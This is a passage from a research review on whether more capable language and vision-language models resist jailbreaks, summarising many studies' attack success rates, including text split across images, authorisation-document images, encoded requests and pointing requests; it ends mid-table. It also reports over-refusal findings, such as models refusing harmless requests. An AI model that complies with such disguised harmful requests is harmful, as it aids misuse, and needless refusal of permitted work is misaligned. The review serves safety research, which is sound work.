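The study measures capability by MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of subjects from physics to law and psychology. A model's score is the share of questions it answers correctly. The researchers convert each score *p* to log-odds, written logit(*p*), and define the capability gap between an attacker with score *a* and a target with score *t* as

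δ = logit(*a*) − logit(*t*).

The gap is positive if the attacker scores higher and negative if the target does. Log-odds give more weight to differences near the top of the scale, where a model has few errors left to remove. A rise from 0.20 to 0.30 adds 0.54 to the log-odds, whereas a rise from 0.89 to 0.99 adds 2.50.

The next step is to convert the ASR to log-odds too. To keep the log-odds finite, the researchers move rates of exactly 0% and 100% inwards by half a request, to 1% and 99% when there are 50 requests. For each target, they then fit a straight line through the results of all the attackers:

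logit(ASR) = *k*δ + *b*.

The slope *k* shows how quickly the log-odds of success rise with the gap. The intercept *b* is the log-odds of success when the attacker and target have equal scores. The researchers estimated the line's uncertainty by refitting it to many random resamples of the data. Converted back to percentages, the line becomes an S-shaped curve that is flat near 0% and 100% and steepest at 50%.

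They also include the undisguised request, treating it as a very weak attacker with a score of about 0.11, which is what random guessing would earn on MMLU-Pro. No attacking model produced this point, but its score is well below those of most real attackers, so it can strongly affect the slope.

Panfilov and colleagues compared four definitions of the gap by the average share of variation that the fitted lines explained (R²). The logarithm of the ratio of the two scores did best (0.66), followed by the difference in log-odds (0.64), the simple difference between scores (0.61) and a measure based on the ratio of error rates (0.57). The researchers still chose log-odds because they expect it to work better for future models near the top of the scale, though this can hardly be tested with existing data.

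### A worked example

Suppose the attacker's score stays at 0.62, the score of the strongest attacker in the study, while the target's rises from 0.50 to 0.80. The attacker's logit is ln(0.62/0.38) = 0.49. The target's logit rises from 0 to ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39, so the gap falls from 0.49 to −0.90. The median line across targets has a slope of 1.73, so the log-odds of success fall by 1.73 × 1.39 = 2.40, which divides the odds by about 11.

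Converting this into percentages also requires the line's position. The paper gives *b* = −0.79 for the median line, but this is unlikely to be the intercept, because most of the individual targets have positive intercepts. It makes more sense as the gap at which the attack succeeds half the time, which gives the formula used for the table, logit(ASR) = 1.73(δ + 0.79).

| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Capability gap δ | Log-odds of success | Predicted ASR |
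|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.49 | 2.21 | 90% |
| 0.60 | 0.08 | 1.51 | 82% |
| 0.70 | −0.36 | 0.75 | 68% |
| 0.80 | −0.90 | −0.18 | 45% |

The target improves by the same amount in each row, but the predicted rate falls by 8, then 14, then 23 percentage points. If −0.79 were the intercept, the rate would fall from 51% to 9%, with the same change in log-odds.

The example assumes that strengthening the target has the same effect as weakening the attacker. Each line's slope comes from comparing different attackers on one target, which doesn't test this assumption. The lines for individual targets suggest that the assumption is sometimes wrong. For the same attacker, they predict a success rate of about 69% against Llama 3.1 8B but 85% against the 70B version, although the larger model scores much higher on MMLU-Pro (0.59 versus 0.41).

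### Stronger attackers and harder targets

An attacker's average success rate rose almost linearly with its MMLU-Pro score, with a rank correlation above 0.84. Part of this is basic competence, since weak models sometimes failed to write an attempt in the required format, which the researchers counted as a failure. Each attacker also rated its own attempts, which might have given better models a second advantage. To check, the researchers kept two attackers fixed and changed only the model doing the rating. Better raters were more accurate at picking out the most promising attempt, but the success rate over all 25 attempts hardly changed. Stronger attackers therefore do better mainly because they write better attacks.

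Attackers' success correlated more strongly with scores in the social sciences, including psychology, than with scores in science and engineering. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that good attackers may rely on persuasion. They acknowledge that the correlation doesn't establish this and that multiple-choice questions don't measure persuasiveness directly.

For each target, the researchers took the highest success rate that any attacker achieved. This rate fell slowly as the target's score approached that of the strongest attacker, 0.62, and quickly once the target was ahead. An S-shaped curve fitted the results with an R² of 0.83 after the researchers excluded four early Llama models as outliers. A curve based only on the Qwen2.5 family predicted the results for closed reasoning models from OpenAI and Google fairly well, but the curves for other model families did worse.

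These results support the view that more capable models are harder to jailbreak, but the evidence is weakest in the range where the curve is steepest. Only closed models scored clearly above 0.62, and their developers don't publish how much safety training the models received. The capability scores of open and closed models may also not be comparable. The researchers tested the open models themselves, without letting them reason in writing first, but took the closed models' scores from an outside evaluator or the developers. If the closed models were allowed to reason in writing, their lead in capability would look larger than it was.

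To save money, the researchers also tested the closed models with only two of the four attack methods, leaving out the two that tended to work best on well-protected open models. Some of the steep fall could therefore come from weaker testing. The gap also explains less of the variation in success rates between attackers for individual closed models, with 29% for OpenAI's o3 compared with 82% for the open model Qwen2.5-32B.

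More capable attackers would provide a better test. If the capability gap causes the fall, the steep part of the curve should move to the right with a stronger attacker. If the closed models' safety training causes it, those models should resist the stronger attacker too.

The curve's position also depends on the attacks and requests. On ClearHarm, a second set of harmful requests, every attacker succeeded more often, but the curves kept their shape. More effective attack methods worked across larger capability gaps. Panfilov and colleagues note that a weak model trained specifically to write jailbreaks could do better than expected from its MMLU-Pro score, although such models have so far often worked poorly on newer targets. These limits apply to their forecast that human red-teamers will become less effective as models improve.

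### What the Llama outliers imply

The four excluded targets are the three sizes of Llama 2 and the 8B version of Llama 3. None scores highly on MMLU-Pro, yet all four resisted much stronger attackers. The fitted lines predict that an attacker with the same score as its target would succeed about 2% of the time on Llama 2 7B and 14% on Llama 3 8B, compared with 94% on Qwen2.5-7B. These figures are rough because the lines fit the Llama 2 models poorly. Even so, the difference between Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5-7B is about 7 in log-odds, almost three times the effect of raising the target's score from 0.50 to 0.80 in the worked example.

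A model can therefore be hard to jailbreak without being very capable. The researchers attribute the exceptions to safety training. Llama 2 is known for refusing harmless requests, and Llama 3 8B appears to have been trained on attacked inputs (adversarial training), which may have prepared it for attacks like these. The study scored only harmful requests, so it can't show how much of Llama 2's resistance was over-refusal. The shared system prompt was Llama 2's own, so it may also have suited the Llama 2 models best. Later Llama models followed the general trend again.

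Excluding the four models is defensible if the question is how capability affects safety under typical training. But the R² of 0.83 describes only the remaining 25 models, and capability would explain less of the variation across all 29.

### An earlier study that points the other way

Ren and colleagues compared jailbreak resistance with general ability in 26 open chat models. They combined 12 capability benchmarks into one score using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination on which the models differ most. That score captured about 71% of the variation in the benchmark results. Models with higher scores tended to be less resistant to three kinds of text-only jailbreak. The rank correlations between score and resistance were −31% for jailbreaks written by people, −43% for those written by a language model and −28% for text found by an optimisation algorithm.

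The researchers defined every safety score so that higher means safer. For jailbreaks, the score is the share of attacks that fail, so a negative correlation with capability means that more capable models were somewhat easier to jailbreak. Panfilov and colleagues cite the study as evidence of the opposite, a negative correlation between capability and attack success, but the results in the 2024 preprint don't support that reading.

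These results don't strongly support the opposite conclusion either. With 26 models, only the −43% correlation would be statistically significant at the 5% level. The correlations with training compute were weaker, between −9% and −23%. In *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, an online summary of the work, adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024) conclude only that jailbreak resistance is not strongly correlated with general ability.

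Differences in method could explain much of the disagreement. Ren and colleagues used fixed attacks prepared in advance by HarmBench's developers, whereas most attacks in the capability-gap study adapted to the target's answers. Ren and colleagues' sample included very small models, which may fail to give a useful harmful answer even when they comply. It also included Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, two of the four models that Panfilov and colleagues excluded. Including a weak but resistant model like Llama 2 7B lowers the correlation between capability and safety. The sample had no closed models, which account for most of the steep fall in the later study.

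A reader of the online summary objected that more capable models tend to be newer, and newer models may have had more safety training, so capability and safety could rise together without one causing the other. This objection applies to both studies. A member of adamk's team agreed that the correlations don't show causation, and added that they depend on the choice of models and benchmarks and might not hold for more capable models.

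### Whether image attacks follow the same pattern

The argument that greater capability protects a model is strongest for attacks that rely on deception. An adversarial perturbation acts directly on the model's internal representation of the image, so it can work without misleading the model about anyone's intentions. A better understanding of the request might therefore not help against it.

Results for image classifiers, which only label pictures, suggest that the kind of attack matters. Ren and colleagues studied 63 classifiers and found that those with higher ordinary accuracy were also more accurate on naturally confusing photographs (a correlation of 98%) but tended to be less resistant to pixel changes computed to fool them (−42%). All 63 had undergone adversarial training, so the result may not carry over to VLMs.

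In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of attack on more than 40 open VLMs. They computed images that made one model, or a group of eight models, answer harmful requests, then tried the same images on other models. The images always worked on the models used to make them, and took about as long to compute whether or not the underlying language model was safety-trained. The images had almost no effect on other models, even ones with the same vision encoder or the same language model.

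Jailbreak images transferred better only between nearly identical models. When two VLMs started from the same components and had overlapping training data, an image made for one raised the other's score for harmful and useful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the original model. Further training also weakened the attack. An image made for a model after one pass through its training data raised the model's score only from about 30% to about 40% once it had completed three passes. However, images made on eight close relatives of a target model worked almost as well as a direct attack for most targets.

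Schaeffer and colleagues suggest two reasons why the images failed to transfer. The first is that how a model's connector passes image information to its language model seems to matter, because an image didn't transfer between two models that differed only in how the connector was trained. The second is that so many images could succeed that the search can find one that exploits quirks of one model and has no effect on another. There are about 10¹⁹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible images of the size in this study, compared with roughly 10¹⁰⁰ possible texts of the length used in a well-known text attack.

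Results from *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* complicate any claim that large models resist images made on small ones because they are more capable. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) computed an image on Qwen2-VL, a 7-billion-parameter open model, and tried it on two much larger commercial models. GPT-5 answered 24% of the harmful requests without the attack and 26% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 30% without the attack and 20% with it. All these rates are multiples of 2%, which would fit a test of 50 requests. If so, the increase on GPT-5 was one extra answer, and the fall on Claude could easily be chance.

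Cui and colleagues point to the difference in size, since the commercial models are at least ten times larger than the model they used to make the image. This is plausible, but the models also differ in their vision encoders, connectors, training data and safety training. Such differences often prevent transfer even between small models of similar ability, so the failure here doesn't show that capability protected the larger ones. It also doesn't show how the larger models would fare against an image computed on them directly, which requires access to their weights.

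No VLM study appears to have tested attackers against targets on the scale of the text-only capability-gap study. A close equivalent would have attacking models devise both the image and the words, and measure each side's ability on visual and written tasks. The closest is a small comparison by Cui and colleagues, who used the 2B and 7B versions of Qwen2-VL to make attack images and tested them on the 3B, 7B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5-VL. The attack generally worked better when the model used to make the image was larger, and worse when the target was larger. A capability gap would produce this pattern, but with only six pairs of models from one developer, it could also arise because some of the models are more alike than others.

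## The view that new visual abilities create new weaknesses

On this view, a more capable model is open to attacks that would fail on a weaker one, because a model cannot carry out a request it does not understand. A VLM that cannot read handwriting will not act on a harmful request in a handwritten note, even if it has had little safety training. Once it can read the note, combine clues from several pictures or follow a diagram, attackers can send it harmful requests in these forms, and its developers have to make sure it refuses them.

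This view is compatible with the idea that capable models are harder to deceive. A model could recognise a harmful request disguised in words and still comply with an undisguised one in a form that its safety training did not cover.

### Why abilities can outrun safety training

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two reasons why safety training fails in text-only models. The first is that developers train a model both to follow instructions and to be safe, and an attacker can write a request that makes these aims conflict. The second, which they call mismatched generalisation, is that pretraining data is far more varied than safety training data, so the model gains abilities that safety training does not cover and can use them to follow harmful instructions.

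"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" compared two OpenAI models on 32 harmful requests, with the answers labelled by hand. When the requests were encoded, the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with 3% and gave unclear answers to 91%, mostly because it could not decode them. GPT-4 could decode them and complied with 34%. GPT-4 was less vulnerable to role-play attacks, the most effective of which succeeded 75% of the time on GPT-4 and 97% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4 had also had extensive safety training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of capability.

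The percentages for encoded requests correspond to 1 harmful answer from GPT-3.5 Turbo and 11 from GPT-4. If unclear answers are excluded, GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with 1 of 3 requests and GPT-4 with 11 of 32, almost the same share. This would mean that GPT-4 was more vulnerable because it understood more requests, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's three clear answers are far too few to establish this.

### Why attack success might rise and then fall

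A simple formula captures the argument. For harmful requests in one particular form, such as text in an image,

ASR = *u* × (1 − *r*),

where *u* is the share of requests that the model understands and *r* is the share of those that it refuses. The figures in this table are invented.

| Stage | Understands (*u*) | Refuses if it understands (*r*) | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability almost absent | 5% | 20% | 4% |
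| Ability emerging | 60% | 20% | 48% |
| Ability reliable, same safety training | 95% | 20% | 76% |
| Safety training extended to this form | 98% | 90% | 10% |

Attack success is highest when the model understands nearly every request but has not learned to refuse requests in this form. The first and last stages have similar success rates, but at the first the model fails to understand the requests, as InstructBLIP did with text in images, while at the last it refuses them.

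Wei and colleagues argue that scale alone will not bring models to the last stage, because safety training is not guaranteed to generalise as far as the abilities do. Their results for Claude v1.3 suggest that a fall in vulnerability can be specific to one kind of attack. Anthropic appears to have trained the model to refuse harmful role-play, and every role-play attack failed. Encoded requests still succeeded 38% of the time, and for each of the 32 requests, at least one of the 28 attacks worked.

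They propose "safety-capability parity" as a remedy, meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. For example, a guard model that cannot decode a message cannot detect harm in it. The same would apply to a guard that reads images less well than the VLM it protects.

The predicted rise and fall in attack success applies to each ability separately. The average success rate of many attacks on a model might show no peak, because new abilities could raise it while safety training catches up with older ones.

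### Pointing at objects

The clearest visual example is the ability of many recent VLMs to answer by marking a point or drawing a box on an image, which lets software click a button or a robot pick up an object. Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, made 15,401 pairs of harmful requests. Both requests in a pair had the same image and question, but one asked for a written answer and the other for a point or box. The table gives the average refusal rates of five VLMs.

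| Kind of harm | Written answer | Point or box | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harm | 62.9% | 19.4% | 43.5 |
| Social stereotypes | 75.9% | 16.7% | 59.2 |
| Physical danger | 43.8% | 12.7% | 31.1 |

Every model refused less often when asked to mark a target with a point or box than when asked for a written answer. For direct harm, the gap was smallest on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which refused 74.1% of requests to mark a target and 93.6% of requests for a written answer. The researchers counted empty answers and boxes around irrelevant objects as refusals, so some of these may have been failures to find the target, and the real gap could be larger. The requests used no jailbreak techniques. A box is less harmful than a page of instructions unless something acts on it.

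A training experiment supports mismatched generalisation as the cause. Shayegani and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, on different mixtures of safety examples. When all the safety examples had written answers, the model's refusal of written requests about direct harm rose from 78.0% to 86.5%, but its refusal of pointing requests fell from 9.7% to 1.8%. When all the examples involved pointing, refusal rose to 95.6% for written requests and 94.2% for pointing requests. The comparison is uneven because the written set contained only 20 refusals and the pointing set contained 100, but the researchers reply that 20 were enough to improve written refusals.

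Their full mixture raised refusal of pointing requests to 96.5% and left accuracy on ordinary pointing almost unchanged (65.5% before, 65.4% after). Attack success fell as predicted, through extended safety training without any gain in capability. Refusal rose from 4.9% to 68.9% for physical danger, which the training data did not cover. The training also increased over-refusal, from 15.3% to 24.7% on a separate set of harmless requests.

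A general safety instruction in the system prompt helped much less. For direct harm, it cut the share of pointing requests that were not refused from 25.9% to 11.2% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 90.3% to 69.0% on Qwen3-VL-8B. Which model it helped more depends on the measure of defence strength. The reduction was larger on Claude as a proportion (57% against 24%), but larger on Qwen in percentage points (21.3 against 14.7) and in log-odds (1.43 against 1.02). The instruction did not help on VisionReasoner-7B, which specialises in locating objects.

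### Reading text and combining clues

*Beyond Text* (Kumar, Jena and colleagues, 2025) claims that newer models are more vulnerable than their predecessors, and names Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples. Its data do not show this, because the study did not test an earlier version of either model. The other Llama model in the study, Llama 4 Scout, belongs to the same generation as Maverick. The study tested Gemini 2.5 Pro only on audio, which made up 1,140 of the 1,900 prompts. Of the rest, 570 were images and 190 were text.

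The study shows that a model can refuse a request in plain text but comply when part of the request arrives as an image. Plain-text requests seldom succeeded. An attack that splits sensitive words between parts of an image succeeded up to 89% of the time on the Llama 4 models for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and up to 40.8% for general harmful content. To comply, a model has to read and combine the fragments, as the theory requires. However, success rates for the weapons requests peaked at 17% to 24% on GLM-4.5V and GPT-4o. The study did not measure how well each model could combine the fragments, so the lower rates could reflect better refusals or poorer understanding.

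The rates may also be higher than such attacks would achieve in general, because Kumar and colleagues left out types of sample that had little effect on the models they were testing. Each image attack used only 100 weapons requests and 60 general ones.

*MMJailBench* provides a more controlled test of whether text in images is especially dangerous. Wang and colleagues combined each of 272 harmful aims with six ways of framing the request, such as fiction or academic analysis, and five kinds of image. They delivered each resulting instruction both as typed text and as text in an image. This produced 16,320 test items per model and 261,120 answers from the 16 models. GPT-5 judged the answers and was also one of the models tested, but its harmfulness scores agreed closely with those of human experts (a weighted kappa of 0.97).

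The same instructions succeeded less often in images than as typed text (40.6% against 50.7%). The models misunderstood 4.1% of the image versions and 0.4% of the typed ones, but excluding these cases still leaves a gap of about 8.5 percentage points, so poor reading explains little of it. Typed instructions succeeded more often in all 18 categories of harm, by 5.8 to 12.5 points.

Most of the average advantage of typed text comes from three models. Wang and colleagues give the size of each model's gap but not its direction, though some of the directions can be worked out from the overall average. The three largest gaps, on LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 (50.5 points), Kimi K2.5 (34.6) and Gemini 3 Flash (34.3), must all favour typed text. Without these three models, the average advantage of typed text falls from 10.1 points to about 3.3. At least one of the other models must have been more vulnerable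 to instructions in images, because the average would otherwise be higher.

This is compatible with the high success rates of FigStep and similar attacks. Studies of those attacks compare an image with a plain request that the model usually refuses. In *MMJailBench*, the typed version already had a framing designed to get past refusals. Framing mattered more than any visual factor. The most and least effective framings differed by over 40 points on average, and by over 90 points on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Putting text in an image can therefore get past a refusal without working better than a well-chosen framing in words.

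### Interpreting what an image means

Wang and colleagues also compared images related to the request with unrelated images. The table gives the increase in attack success for each type over the 34.8% rate with no image.

| Image | Increase in points |
|---|---|
| Authorisation document | 13.0 |
| Identity credential | 10.5 |
| Work scenario | 10.1 |
| Professional role | 8.8 |
| Dangerous context | 8.5 |
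| Blank | 2.2 |
| Random noise | 0.8 |
| Nature scene | 0.7 |

The added risk comes mostly from the image's meaning, since a blank picture or a landscape made little difference. An authorisation document may make a request seem legitimate, but this only works on a model that can recognise the document. The ranking of the five kinds of relevant image is less certain, because their average rates differ by less than 3 points in the separate results for each model.

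Those separate results weakly suggest that greater capability changes which images work better. On GLM-4.1V-9B, an open model, attacks succeeded more often with dangerous images than with authorisation documents (75.3% against 71.2%). On the commercial GLM-4.6V, documents were more effective (82.1% against 70.7%). The Qwen models show a similar shift, from a 2-point advantage for dangerous images on Qwen2.5-VL-7B to a 7-point advantage for documents on the commercial Qwen3-VL-Plus. Overall, documents were more effective than dangerous images on six of the eight commercial models but only three of the eight open ones. This would make sense if stronger models pay more attention to signs of authority. But the study did not measure capability, and commercial models differ from open ones in many other ways.

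Wang and colleagues also found that Gemma 3 12B's internal representations of requests with documents and requests with dangerous images grew further apart in later layers. The difference appeared in every category of harm. They did not test whether changing these representations would change the model's answers, so the evidence is correlational.

### Whether reasoning or lost safety training explains the reasoning models

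The ability to reason over images might also make a model more vulnerable. In *VisCRA*, Sima, Cong and colleagues (2025) measured attack success on HADES, a benchmark of 750 samples that express harmful intent through images and the text on them. The rate was 30.3% on Qwen2.5-VL, 32.2% on MM-Eureka-Qwen and 65.1% on R1-Onevision. They attribute the increase largely to better visual reasoning, which they think lets a model give more detailed and coherent answers to harmful requests.

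MM-Eureka-Qwen and R1-Onevision are both fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-VL, made by different teams, so the three models are not successive steps in capability. If learning to reason were enough to make a model vulnerable, MM-Eureka-Qwen should also have become much easier to attack, but its 2-point rise could easily be chance. MM-Eureka's developers used reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards, whereas R1-Onevision's developers also trained it to imitate written examples of reasoning. Imitating examples that contain no refusals could make a model less likely to refuse. However, Sima and colleagues did not compare how well the two models reason, so R1-Onevision might also be more vulnerable because it reasons more.

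Removing the images is one way to separate the explanations. *Think in Safety* (Lou, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced the images in MM-SafetyBench with captions and tested several models and their reasoning-tuned versions. If better visual reasoning caused the extra vulnerability, the gap in vulnerability between a model and its reasoning-tuned version should shrink without images. The version of MM-Eureka in this table is based on InternVL2.5.

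| Model | ASR with images | ASR with captions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 66.5% | 48.2% |
| R1-Onevision | 79.6% | 65.0% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 59.6% | 48.6% |
| MM-Eureka | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 38.5% | 58.5% |
| LLaVA-CoT | 72.3% | 60.1% |

The gap between R1-Onevision and Qwen2.5-VL was 13 points with images and 17 with captions, so visual reasoning cannot explain most of it. Weakened safety training is the more likely cause, though the test does not rule out an effect of reasoning in words.

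By contrast, LLaVA-CoT, a reasoning-tuned version of Llama 3.2 Vision, was 34 points more vulnerable than the original with images but less than 2 points more vulnerable with captions. Llama 3.2 Vision was much more cautious when an image was present, and LLaVA-CoT seems to have lost that caution. The caption test cannot show whether the cause is better visual reasoning or a loss of safety behaviour specific to images.

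Plain written requests provide another check because they involve neither an image nor a disguise. *SafeMLRM* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) rated the harmfulness of answers from 0 to 5. For plain requests about illegal activity, the average was 0.04 for Qwen2.5-VL and 3.55 for the final answers of R1-Onevision, which again points to weakened safety training. But the average was also higher for MM-Eureka-Qwen, at 2.03, although that model differed little from its original in the study by Sima and colleagues. Some of the increase could come from the template Fang and colleagues used to make the reasoning models write out their thoughts before answering, because they did not use it for the original models.

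A general loss of safety training does not fit the results for Mulberry-Llama, another reasoning model in that study. It still refused openly harmful requests but was much easier to attack through images than the Llama model it was based on. Both models were rated 0.10 on plain requests about illegal activity, but with jailbreak images Mulberry-Llama's rating was 3.38 and the original's was 0.76.

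Text-only results support the idea that the training method matters. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after two kinds of reasoning training. Training models to imitate written examples raised the share of harmful answers by an average of 25 percentage points, while reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, lowered it by 3.

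That average may understate the risk of reinforcement learning, because it includes mathematics models that had little safety training to lose. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which did have safety training, gave harmful answers to 9.9% of requests in the largest dataset. Reinforcement learning raised the rate to 15.7%, compared with 27.5% and 50.3% for two models that had learned from written examples.

Other researchers place more of the blame on reinforcement learning. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026) attributes the vulnerability of multimodal reasoning models to rewards that favour correct answers over safe ones. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compares imitation, reinforcement learning and distillation from a stronger model, and finds that reasoning training worsens at least one aspect of trustworthiness. Imitation can make models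 refuse too much as well as too little. On short ethics questions, it raised refusals of harmless inputs from 0.5% to 82.7%.

Weakened safety training explains the higher attack success against R1-Onevision better than improved visual reasoning does. The evidence for the Llama-based models is less clear. None of these comparisons tests whether longer reasoning can protect a model whose safety training is intact.

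### Which abilities have been shown to raise risk

The evidence that a new visual ability creates a weakness is strongest for the ability to return points and boxes. Models refuse the same request far less often when told to answer with points or boxes, and safety training on requests in that form removes most of the difference. Interpreting the meaning of images also creates risk, because relevant images raise attack success while meaningless ones hardly do. This risk may grow as models get better at interpreting images, but that has not been shown.

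Attacks such as FigStep only work on models that can read text in images, so gaining this ability removes a protection. Among the models in *MMJailBench*, however, text was on average no more dangerous in an image than when typed. The ability to combine clues spread over several pictures plausibly raises risk, and the Llama 4 results are consistent with this, but a proper test would need weaker models that cannot combine them. The claim that understanding diagrams also creates a weakness is based on analogy, since none of these studies varies that ability separately. Reasoning-tuned VLMs are often easier to jailbreak, but no experiment has yet added visual reasoning to a model while keeping its safety training intact.

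## The view that safety training matters more than capability

On this view, a model's resistance to jailbreaks depends mainly on what its developer did to make it safe, and only weakly on its size or general ability. Developers choose how many safety examples to train on, which kinds of attack these cover and how readily the model should refuse. The early Llama models fit this view well because they resisted much stronger attackers despite low capability scores.

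If safety training matters more than capability, larger models should not be consistently safer than smaller ones from the same family, and models of similar ability should differ widely in how vulnerable they are to jailbreaks. Retraining a model for safety should also change its vulnerability a great deal, even though its size stays the same.

### Different sizes of the same vision-language model

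In *Jailbreaking Multimodal Large Language Models using Multi-Clip Video*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested eight VLMs that accept video. For each of 1,460 harmful requests, they generated four two-second clips of related scenes and joined them into one video. They either typed the request beside the video or displayed it as text within the video. A judge model scored each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. The table gives the success rates with all four clips for the three model families they tested in more than one size.

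| Model | Request typed | Request in the video |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.7% | 80.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 81.1% | 82.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 57.6% | 76.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 57.4% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.0% | 67.6% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 58.1% | 65.3% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 62.7% | 67.1% |

In the Qwen2.5-VL family, the middle size was the most vulnerable and the largest was the least. The larger Qwen3-VL was more vulnerable than the smaller one to typed requests but less vulnerable to requests in the video. The larger InternVL3.5 was more vulnerable than the smaller one to both, though the difference of 1.8 percentage points for video requests could easily be chance.

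Even the length of the video can change which model size is more vulnerable. When the request appeared in a video with one clip, Qwen2.5-VL-72B was more vulnerable than the 7B version (74.5% against 69.0%), but with four clips the 7B version was more vulnerable. The strict scoring may also make larger models look more vulnerable if they write more complete answers, because a partly harmful answer doesn't count as a successful attack.

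Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied 17 VLMs, including two with 34 billion parameters, in *Align is not Enough*. They computed adversarial images and text on two 7B models and tried them on others. Existing attacks lost much of their effect on other models, particularly larger ones. But they also transferred poorly between different models of about the same size, so, as in the tests by Cui and colleagues, the failures don't show that size protected the larger models.

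### Why two or three sizes cannot establish a trend

Two sizes always show either a rise or a fall. With three sizes, two of the six possible orders of the success rates are a steady rise or a steady fall, so a third of families would show a steady trend even if size had no effect and every order were equally likely. That proportion falls to 2 in 24 (8%) with four sizes and 2 in 120 (1.7%) with five. A steady trend in a single family therefore needs at least five sizes to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

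Adding test questions doesn't separate the effect of size from the effect of training. With 1,460 requests, the rates for Qwen2.5-VL are precise enough to show that the 32B version was more vulnerable to typed requests than the 7B version. But the developer may also have trained the two versions differently, so size may not be the reason.

### Families with more sizes, under text-only attacks

In *JailBound*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried text-only attacks on 46 models, including several families with more sizes. They started from written jailbreaks and used each open model's weights to strengthen them against that model. The table gives the success rates of the attacks they optimised for maximum effect.

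| Family | Success rate at each size |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B: 38.4%; 1.5B: 19.8%; 3B: 51.2%; 7B: 57.8%; 14B: 71.6%; 32B: 26.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.8B: 28.2%; 4B: 52.4%; 9B: 71.6%; 27B: 45.0%; 35B: 33.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 1B: 24.4%; 4B: 46.0%; 9B: 60.4%; 12B: 65.4%; 27B: 37.4% |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 1B: 31.4%; 3B: 44.6%; 8B: 61.2%; 11B: 65.0% |
| Vicuna | 7B: 54.0%; 13B: 58.4%; 33B: 63.0% |

In the first three families, a middle size was the most vulnerable. This is weak evidence of a pattern, because it would happen in all three about 24% of the time if every order were equally likely. The smooth rise and fall in Qwen3.5 and Gemma 3 is stronger evidence. Only 14 of the 120 possible orders of five sizes rise to a single peak in the middle and then fall, so both families would do so by chance about 1.4% of the time.

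Vulnerability that rises and then falls as models get larger would make sense if small models failed to understand the attacks and large ones recognised the harm. Wu and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, but they didn't test it, and they warn against inferring a capacity threshold from the results.

Transfer results suggest that Qwen2.5's attack success rate fell between the 14B and 32B models partly because the search for attacks on the 32B model was weak. Attacks optimised directly on the 32B model succeeded 26.4% of the time. When Wu and colleagues optimised attacks on the 14B model and tried them on the 32B model, the transfer success rate was 48.4%, the highest in the family. Even if that rate counts only attacks that had worked on the 14B model, about 35% of all the attacks must have worked on the 32B model, so the direct search missed some that exist. The 14B model's peak also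 appeared only after optimisation. The original prompts succeeded 16.4% of the time on the 14B model, compared with 18.8% on the 7B model.

In *Strata-Sword*, Zhao, Duan and colleagues (2025) claim a clearer trend, that models from the same family become safer as they grow. They used text-only attacks, sorted into three levels by how much reasoning a model needs to recognise the harm. On the English tests, the average attack success rate was 57.7% for Vicuna-7B and 42.6% for Vicuna-13B. It was 48.7% for the 7B version of DeepSeek-R1 and 34.0% for the 14B version, and 61.3% for Mistral-7B and 45.8% for Mistral-Large.

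The Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families don't follow this trend as closely. The English average was 13.7% for Llama 3.1 8B and 16.7% for the 70B version. For Qwen3, it was 31.6% at 8B, 27.7% at 14B and 30.3% at 32B. The increase for Llama is small enough to be due to chance, but a model almost nine times as large should have done clearly better if safety improved steadily with size.

Comparisons between families have the same problem of small numbers. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) sent 250 prompts to each of seven text-only models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They conclude that size doesn't predict robustness, because the rank correlation between size and attack success was not statistically significant (−0.64, *p* = 0.12). But with seven models, a correlation has to reach about 0.79 in either direction to be significant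 at the 5% level, so the result is compatible with either no effect of size or a strong protective one.

Differences between models of the same size are easier to see. The attacks succeeded 62.0% of the time on Mistral-7B and 29.2% on Qwen2.5-7B. Mistral-7B also gave harmful or partly harmful answers to 46% of plain requests, compared with 4% for Qwen2.5-7B, so much of the difference seems to come from basic refusal behaviour. Niloy and Rahaman did not check their judge against human labels, and most of the answers it counted were only partly harmful. They found that a large gap between Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B (16.8% against 40.8%) came from a rule-based judge that missed refusals written with curly apostrophes. With the other judge, the rates were 17.2% and 18.4%.

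### The same model with different safety training

The most direct evidence for this view comes from models that differ in safety training but not in size. Zhao and colleagues tested two 14B models alongside versions with added safety training. The Oyster versions were trained either on example answers alone or also with ORPO, a method that uses pairs of better and worse answers. RealSafe is another team's safety-trained version of the DeepSeek model. The table gives the average success rates on the English text-only tests.

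| Version | Qwen3-14B | DeepSeek-R1-14B |
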